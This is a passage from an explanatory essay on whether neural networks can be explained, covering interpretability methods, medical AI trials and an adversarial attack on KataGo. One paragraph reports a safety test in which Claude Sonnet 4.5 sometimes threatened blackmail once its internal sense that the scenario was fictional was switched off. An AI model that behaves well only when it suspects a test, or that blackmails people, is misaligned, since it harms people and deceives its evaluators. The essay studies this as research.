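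A graph also explains only one prompt. To explain the whole model, researchers would like to read the weights between features without running the model on any particular text. But because millions of features share the same neurons, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. For example, many of the largest weights of a feature for saying the name of a game connected it to features with no clear connection to games. The researchers could filter out much of this interference by checking which features are active together in real text, but the filter also changed which connections looked important.

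These limits apply to the first version of the method, which others have since worked on. Anthropic released tools for applying it to open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring networks, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. Better tools could raise the success rate from a quarter of prompts to nearly all if the failures occur because current tools are too crude, but not if those answers have no short explanation.

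### The argument from size

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that many answers have no short explanation. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large networks to the weather, living things and minds. All of these consist of huge numbers of parts with weak effects on one another. Meteorologists forecast rain and psychologists explain decisions by studying higher-level patterns rather than every molecule or neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same.

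Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation that fits in a paragraph would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton making the similar point that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in pictures, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

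The billion-to-one ratio compares the whole model with an explanation of one answer. Much of a language model's size comes from the range of things it can deal with, and an explanation of the answer "Austin" needn't include anything Claude has learned about tennis. So the ratio is a reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain everything Claude does, but not that a paragraph could explain how it answered the question about Dallas.

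Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary that keeps the general pattern will lose those exceptions, which are likely to include dangerous failures. Claude's answer of 91 is a harmless exception that a good summary had missed.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had earlier used the argument about size to make a claim about what is possible in principle. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he imagines a bank's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank explains a refusal by citing only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different. If it reports everything, nobody can understand the report.

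Yampolskiy therefore treats explaining a decision as lossless compression, which means making a file smaller so that a computer can still restore every detail. This can't always work. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter string. The same is true at every length. He concludes that some decisions of a superintelligent system will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

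The count proves that some strings have no shorter version, but not that any particular network's weights are among them. The clock network's weights, for instance, follow a short, regular procedure. A large model may contain both regular procedures and masses of detail with no pattern, and counting strings doesn't establish how much of each.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that the explainable part of a language model is worth little. If readable rules could completely describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules can't be complete and that whatever makes language models better must be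 in the part they leave out.

The comparison with expert systems is the weak step in the argument. Their history shows how much knowledge specialists could put into words and engineers could write down by hand. Rules that researchers extracted from a trained network might be far more numerous and quite different, so the failure of expert systems doesn't show that no such rules exist. Even if no complete set of rules exists, some valuable abilities may still be explainable. For example, induction heads explain much of a model's ability to copy a name from earlier in a text.

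Cheng also cites a theorem that supports the more modest conclusion that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. That seems right, and Fleisher accepts the same limit for simple models of a bank's network. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful for finding a model's most dangerous blind spots.

### Useful compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they don't require it to be lossless. A zip file compresses a document without loss, but it doesn't help anyone understand the document. Lossless compression therefore isn't enough for an explanation, and the Dallas case suggests that it isn't necessary either. "From Dallas to Texas to Austin" leaves out almost everything that happens inside Claude, but it correctly predicted what Claude would say with California in place of Texas.

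How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a rough account may be enough to steer a model roughly, but that guaranteeing something about a safety-critical system takes a much more precise one.

Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that people could understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and help from good explanations, notes and other tools. The weak form is that they could understand most of what is important. Both would be false if large networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, ideas that affect the output but that no amount of teaching could convey to a person.

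The evidence for the principle is mixed. The graphs for Dallas and 36 + 59 consist mostly of ideas people already have, but researchers chose those examples because they could understand them. At least one concept from AlphaZero helped a grandmaster before anyone could put it into words. This is a small reason for optimism, because people may be able to learn a concept that nobody can define.

### Networks with most of the weights removed

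Another way to get shorter explanations is to train a network that is easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons.

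The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

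One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. If the value is positive, the model closes the text with a double mark. A person can easily hold this explanation in mind. When the researchers removed the circuit but kept the rest of the model, the model did the task badly.

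A second circuit, with seven parts and four connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (these numbers are invented). A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket. A nested list with two in ten averages 0.2, so it writes two. But if the nested list has two opening brackets in 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1, and we would expect the model to write only one closing bracket when two are needed.

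The circuit led Gao and colleagues to expect that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them. The researchers could also make the model write too many brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Here a short explanation led researchers to an unusual case they might never have tested otherwise, which is a good answer to the complaint that short explanations lose the unusual cases.

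This is still a very small success. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary network of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep sparse networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect such networks will probably never match the most capable models. They also admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

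They have therefore begun to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model with a translator between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and passed the translated change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

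Later work has looked at single weights instead of whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes a complete account of a sparse network more plausible, but no one could hold the explanations of millions of weights in mind.

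### A few dozen concepts at a time

The most striking result of 2026 concerns ordinary Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make Claude more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity affects the model's later activity, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. In simplified form, the calculation is:

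word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the activity at one point in the text, J is the table of average effects, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. Averaging matters because a pattern may favour a word in any single text for reasons specific to that text. The highest-scoring words form a short list that anyone can read.

The lists often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude has to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The pattern for "spider" becomes active partway through, and Claude answers 8. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. In prompts about France, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and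 currency all changed to match. Claude therefore uses the same pattern in several different calculations.

Only a few dozen of these concepts are active at once, and they make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason through several steps without writing them down. The tasks where people would most like to follow the model's reasoning therefore depend heavily on a part of the model small enough for a person to read.

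But the list shows only which concepts are active, not how the model gets from "spider" to 8, and it leaves out more than nine-tenths of the activity. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Its skill at writing Spanish must depend on something these patterns don't show.

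Gurnee and colleagues call the method approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside review of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Even an incomplete list of the patterns active inside a model can reveal something that its answers alone would not. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads invented emails that give it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It never does so, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" are active while it reads. When the researchers switched off patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test may therefore have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

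### Partial or full understanding

Results like this support researchers who have given up on explaining everything. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give less priority to a common type of sparse dictionary, after disappointing results. In one comparison, the dictionaries were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team turned to partial understanding that helps with a specific task, where researchers can compare an explanation with other ways of doing that task.

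Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on sparse networks, by contrast defends full understanding as a goal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which he co-wrote, concedes that this kind of research has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, and calls it "a very ambitious bet". It argues that an explanation at the level of single connections relies on fewer assumptions and so can give more confidence. A researcher can see every connection in the quotation-mark circuit, but has to trust the dictionary, the corrections and the hand-made groups when tracing Claude's features.

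The two sides disagree partly because they have different problems in mind. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that works, and it can test one on examples. A full explanation would add little if a simple detector does better. But nobody can collect examples of a failure they haven't thought of. The bracket circuit was useful because it led to a prediction about lists the researchers hadn't tried.

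In practice the two groups differ less than their slogans suggest. Gao and colleagues accept that explaining a leading model completely would be too expensive with their method. They propose training a sparse model to match an ordinary one only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception. This would explain part of the model in full detail, and the DeepMind team could judge the explanation by whether it helps to detect deception.

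### Explanations that no person reads

If a complete explanation is too long for a person, a computer might hold it instead. To some extent this already happens. Nobody has read all 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would take 57 years of nonstop reading at one minute each. Researchers rely on a computer to find the few hundred that mattered for one answer. Gao and colleagues expect to need automated methods to make sense of the circuits for complex behaviour, and hope sparse circuits will give those methods simpler pieces to work with.

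The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to drop the requirement that people understand the explanation. Its researchers treat an explanation as a formal argument, which a program could find and check, for why a network behaves as it does. The argument could be as long as the network. A person would use it to answer narrower questions, such as whether a model approved a loan today for the same reasons it approved loans during testing. If the reasons were different, the program could raise an alarm without anyone having to understand them.

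This would avoid the argument from size, since a computer can handle terabytes of weights and billions of steps. It would still leave the small, patternless errors that weakened compact proofs, so the Center's researchers look for arguments that are less strict than proofs. Such arguments are easier to find but can be wrong.

A refused applicant might learn from such an argument that the bank's model had worked in its usual way, but she wouldn't get a reason she could correct or contest, and she would have to trust the program that checked the argument.

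## Medical tools trusted on their results: the case for accepting opacity

Patients regularly trust treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium to steady moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still not sure why it works. For most of a century, doctors gave people aspirin for pain because they had seen that it worked, without knowing how.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people should judge medical AI by its results, as they do other medical tools. As part of his case, he argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

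### Why medicine tests its theories

In 2019 Alex John London compared medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete. Medical theories have many more gaps, so a convincing account of why a treatment should work is only weak evidence that it does.

Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer more often, and died more often, than the comparison group, although many people had expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. The researchers stopped the trial early. Drugs usually enter development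 because a theory suggests they will work, but about nine in ten never win approval.

London concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this view reliabilism and says it rests on consistency, meaning that an AI model should have to meet the same standards of evidence as any other medical treatment. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand can also mean missing more cases of disease. Among 1,000 people with a disease, a tool that detects 90% of cases misses 100, and one that detects 87% misses 130.

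London wants regulators to limit each tool to the tasks on which researchers have tested it. Hospitals would compare it with existing care in trials and keep checking it afterwards.

Lithium is an imperfect comparison, though. A tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, while a network's accuracy depends on the patients and scanners that supply its inputs, and the manufacturer can change its weights. Doctors accept not knowing how lithium works, but they watch its effects closely and give patients regular blood tests, because a helpful dose is not far below a harmful one.

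### A double standard

Some philosophers who favour acceptance also complain of a double standard. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could produce a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Few doctors or judges could meet the same standard. A judge can list the facts that made a sentence longer, but can't say how the brain turned them into a number of years. Research on courts suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, whatever reasons the judges give.

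Geoffrey Hinton offers a simpler example in an interview with Persuasion. He asks which seems more natural, that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. He says most men in our culture choose the first at once, without reasoning, and adds, "You cannot explain that with logic." He mentions a possible reason, that dogs are loud and chase cats, but nobody can show that it produced the answer. Lee makes much the same point by comparing networks with intuitive judgement.

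Requiring reasons doesn't guarantee good ones either. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people asked if they could skip the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often when they added that they had to make copies, although this was presumably true of everyone in the queue.

On this view, how much openness society demands should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. People should expect roughly the same explanation for a machine's decision as for an official's, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. The philosophers allow a stricter standard for machines if machines become far more accurate and less biased than people.

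The argument is right that human experts are opaque too, but they differ from networks in two ways the argument omits. First, a doctor can ask a specialist whether she considered a particular finding, and the specialist can look again if she didn't. Second, screening programmes have two radiologists read the same image because each may notice something the other missed, but every copy of a network would miss the same things, in every hospital that used it.

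### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for trusting a tool on its results comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or reading supported by an AI system. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

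The AI system was version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product that scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10. It also marked suspicious places on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Standard screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so the new method took about 112, with roughly one examination in eight going to a second radiologist.

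The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive. If using the AI system had led radiologists to overlook cancers, many of those cancers should have shown up as interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
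| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference only just small enough to be due to chance.

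The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but it did not prove that AI support reduces them. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers is true only of the count. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not much worse, and had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The range of uncertainty ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which was within that limit, so the method passed. If AI support made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still appear in about 41% of such trials.

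The rise in sensitivity is harder to put down to chance, but it doesn't show how many women benefited. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. If all 76 would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. But finding a small cancer early helps a woman only if it would have grown, and only longer follow-up can show how many would have.

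Even with these reservations, the trial is strong evidence for London's view. The researchers could find out whether women did at least as well without knowing why an examination scored 10. However, they tested the AI system together with radiologists, at least one of whom read every examination. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, told AJMC that the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which is a much smaller step than letting it read mammograms alone.

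### How asthma came to look protective

A tool can also do well on old records and be dangerous to use. The standard example appears in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, but dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, as about one in ten did. Caruana (2017) explains in slides for a talk that hospitals could have used the predictions to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit those at high risk.

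A neural network made the most accurate predictions of which pneumonia patients would die. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew this was because hospitals usually put such patients straight into intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

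Some invented figures show how the records misled the programs:

| Patients | Care | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Usual | 10 |
| With asthma | Intensive | 6 |
| With asthma | Usual | 16 |

The last row is missing from the records, because hospitals never treated asthma patients that way. A program that learns from the first two rows will rate asthma patients as the safer group. If a hospital then sends them home, their risk rises from 6% to 16% or more.

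Testing the program on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Asthma patients in those records also received intensive care and tended to survive, so its low-risk predictions for them would look correct. In his slides, Caruana describes an imaginary model trained on a million patients that scores 0.95 on a common measure, the AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Caruana says such a model isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

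### A model that doctors can read and correct

Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which works like the bank's scorecard except that it learns the points from data:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve or a short table that shows how many points a patient gets for that one fact. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of facts. A further formula turns the score into a probability of death:

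probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a patient without asthma scores −2.2, which gives a risk of 10%. If the model has learned to add −0.55 for asthma, an otherwise identical patient with asthma scores −2.75, a risk of 6%. A doctor who reads the model sees the minus sign next to asthma, knows it reflects intensive care, and can change the number. Replacing −0.55 with 0.55 raises the asthma patient's risk to 16%. In a neural network, the effect of asthma would be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody could correct it by changing one number.

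However, the records can't supply the corrected number. The doctor has to get it from medical knowledge or other studies, and could get it wrong.

The readable model also revealed two errors that nobody had suspected. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the model gave lower risks to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, as it had to patients with asthma. The researchers had missed these errors because the rule-learning program of the 1990s produced no rules about either condition. They now believe that the neural network had learned the same errors. If they had found a way to correct the network for asthma alone, they might have put it to use with the other two errors still in it.

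The readable models seem to lose little accuracy in this case. According to the same conference abstract, the newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, says more cautiously that they are "often as accurate as full complexity models". Both claims come from people who developed the method and concern records in which every column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure.

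### Would a trial have caught the error?

London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. The low risk for asthma patients is correct as a forecast of who will die under usual hospital practice. It becomes an error only when someone uses it to decide who needs care, so he would require researchers to test that use in a trial. He also warns that doctors who can see how many points a readable model gives each fact may mistake those facts for causes. Hospital records can link a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital, for example, but this doesn't mean that a positive test keeps people well.

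A trial of the decision might still have missed the harm. Suppose researchers assign 5,000 pneumonia patients to the tool and 5,000 to usual care, and 250 in each group have asthma. At the invented death rates above, 15 of the asthma patients and 475 of the others die under usual care, 490 in all. If the tool takes intensive care away from the asthma patients and changes nothing else, 40 of them die, and the total is 515. Chance alone would produce a difference of 25 or more in about four trials out of ten, so the totals would not reveal the harm. If the tool also saved 25 other patients, the two totals would be equal.

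The harm would be obvious to anyone who counted the asthma patients separately. A difference as large as 40 deaths against 15 would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand. But the researchers would have to think of asthma in advance, or check so many groups of patients that some differences would appear by chance. By reading the model, they learned which groups to check before anybody had died. Because reading a model and running a trial serve different purposes, a hospital that can do both has good reason to.

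### Readable models or added explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalized this lesson, arguing that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She also rejected the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate.

Others share her doubts about explanations added afterwards but don't conclude that opaque tools should be abandoned. In a paper summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues distinguish a tool that decides with a readable formula from an opaque one with a readable approximation added, as with LIME. Suppose a network reports a tumour and an added explanation highlights a pale patch on the scan. The doctor now knows where to look but still has to work out whether the patch is a tumour or a scar, and the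 explanation would have highlighted it in either case.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a tool behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. Researchers could easily test the claim about accuracy by giving the same tool to two groups of doctors, with explanations for only one group, and comparing their results.

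A less accurate tool could even be the better choice if doctors follow it more often. In an invented example, doctors on their own are right in 80% of cases, an opaque tool in 95% and a readable one in 92%, and whether doctors follow a tool is unrelated to who is right. If they follow the opaque tool half the time, they are right in 87.5% of cases. If they follow the readable tool nine times out of ten, they are right in 90.8%. However, clear reasons might also persuade doctors to follow bad advice, and London can answer that a trial of the whole procedure, like MASAI, already includes the doctors' behaviour.

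Rudin's rule is easiest to follow where the inputs already mean something to people, as they do in the pneumonia records. A mammogram consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and no short formula based on them is likely to find tumours. Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that the larger a model is, the more its explanation has to leave out. Sarkar thinks this matters less than it seems, because useful models usually come before explanations. Astronomers, for example, predicted the movements of the planets accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. But Sarkar counts diagnosis among the areas where mistakes are so serious that explanation is essential.

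### Suggesting an answer or vouching for it

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that a network's opacity is harmless when the network only suggests an idea that people then test by other means. The argument uses an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody minds as long as the experiment works.

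One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric measurements and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed. Three of the measurements contributed most to the network's accuracy. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, looked for knots that contradicted it, corrected it, and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be sound even if the network's predictions had been random.

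His other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, hardly better than guessing, and a network reached 0.85. Researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. The improved theory then had to be justified independently of the network, by fitting the physics and predicting aftershocks.

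Duede argues that opacity becomes a problem when people treat the network's output as the finding. His example is medical diagnosis, where a doctor who can't say why the network chose one diagnosis over another may have reason to doubt that the decision is justified. He adds that success on stored test data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires. London could agree with that, since he asks for trials, but they differ over whether a good trial is enough when nobody can inspect the reasoning.

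Breast screening falls partly on each side of Duede's line. A high score works like the network's hint about knots, because radiologists then examine the images, and doctors confirm a cancer with further tests before they treat it. But after a low score, only one radiologist examines the images, and if that radiologist sees nothing, the woman goes home without further tests, partly because of that score. The count of interval cancers mattered so much in MASAI because it was the only check on the women whom screening had cleared. The pneumonia tool would have had the same weakness, since a hospital that sends a patient home as low-risk may not find out that it was wrong until she is dying.

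### When acceptance is reasonable

These cases suggest three conditions for relying on a tool that nobody can explain. First, the use has to be stable: the tool, its task and the people it serves must stay close to what researchers tested. A software update can change the tool. The comparison of Transpara's versions found that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers the two were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version looks better, but under MASAI's rules it would send different women's images to a second radiologist, and the trial tested only the older one. A hospital that updates the software is relying on a reasonable guess that the trial's results will carry over.

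Outcomes also have to be measurable, including for people the tool does not flag. Swedish researchers could follow women for two years and count the cancers. A hospital that records only what happens to the patients it admits would never discover its mistakes about those it sent home.

Finally, people must be able to recover from errors. A second reader, a confirming test before surgery, or another screening two years later can catch them. Some missed cancers will no longer be curable by then, but radiologists miss cancers too, so the harm from a tool's errors should be compared with the harm that existing care already does. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque tools that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

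Even when all three conditions hold, there is little reason to accept an opaque model if a readable one does the job equally well. A decision to refuse a loan, for instance, is based on records with named columns, and the applicant needs reasons she can dispute.

### General-purpose models in 2026

Language models such as Claude meet these conditions much less well than Transpara does. Transpara does one task with one kind of image. A hospital can ask a general-purpose model to summarise a patient's history, suggest a diagnosis or advise on a drug, and may word each request differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes tools that point out findings in images or during procedures from tools that help with open-ended reasoning, where a doctor has to combine unstructured information into a diagnosis and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy,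 where researchers have run randomised trials. Success in those areas is weak evidence of how well a language model advises on a complicated patient.

Time is another obstacle. Nearly five years passed between when the first woman joined MASAI and when the final results were published. AI companies release new general-purpose models within months, so a trial that long would report on a model most users had abandoned years before. Shorter trials can measure outcomes that appear quickly, but those are seldom the outcomes that matter most to patients.

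Many answers are also never checked later. If a patient asks a chatbot whether a headache needs a doctor and then stays home, there is no biopsy and often no record. Whether a bad answer can be corrected depends on who receives it. A doctor may notice a mistake in a draft letter, while a patient alone at home may act on it. The model's written reasons don't solve this, because they can leave out what led to the answer.

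A hospital could still satisfy the conditions for a single use. It could keep one version of a model, use it only to find discharge letters that fail to mention a drug allergy, compare its results with the staff's, and continue to check a sample of letters each week. Nobody would need to know how the model processes the letters for that task. The same model used as an open-ended medical adviser does not reliably meet any of the three conditions. Even a tool with a fixed version, one task and an excellent record can fail on inputs that nobody has tried, as the Go program KataGo did.

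## A Go program whose record hid a weakness

By 2022 few programs had a better record than KataGo. It had learned Go from more than 56 million games, nearly all against itself, and professionals had practiced against it and used it to check their own games since 2019. With even a modest search it played better than any human, so anyone who judged it by results alone would have trusted it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating it.

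### An opponent that was bad at Go

The second program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's next move, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, moving on to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Later the researchers also let KataGo search further ahead.

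The first weakness this turned up was almost silly. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. When KataGo played without any search, the opponent got it to pass at a moment when passing lost the game, and won 99.9% of the time. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning was then above 99.5%. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. (The rule caused a new problem, because there are positions where any move other than a pass loses stones.)

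They then repeated the training against the protected version, and the opponent found a different attack. It took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo and less than 2% as many games. The new attack also worked against KataGo without the extra rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
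| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also picked five positions from lost games in which KataGo could still have won, and ran it with a billion simulations on each. It chose a losing move in all five.

The opponent plays Go poorly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to ordinary amateurs. A novice on the research team beat it twice, and it ended up with a beginner's rank after playing over 2,300 games on a public server.

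One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the attack by studying the opponent's games. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anybody. *Human games* includes his win over a KataGo that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

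### Stones in a ring

The attack works because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. Here is a small ring, with X for Black and O for White:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

Black's 14 stones form a ring around five white ones, and more white stones surround the ring. The ring and the five white stones share a single liberty, the empty point in the middle. If it is Black's turn, Black plays there, captures the five stones and saves the ring. If it is White's turn, White plays there and captures all 14.

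In a real game the ring is larger and has more liberties, so the danger builds over many moves. The attacker places a few stones that look lost, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties. But it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that Pelrine analysed, a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

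*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions are rare in human games but that a simple strategy reliably produces them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, commenting under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, guesses that large rings in real danger arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. At that rate, 56 million games could still contain up to 56,000 of them. A person can apply the rule about liberties to a ring after hearing it once.

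### Where the mistake comes from

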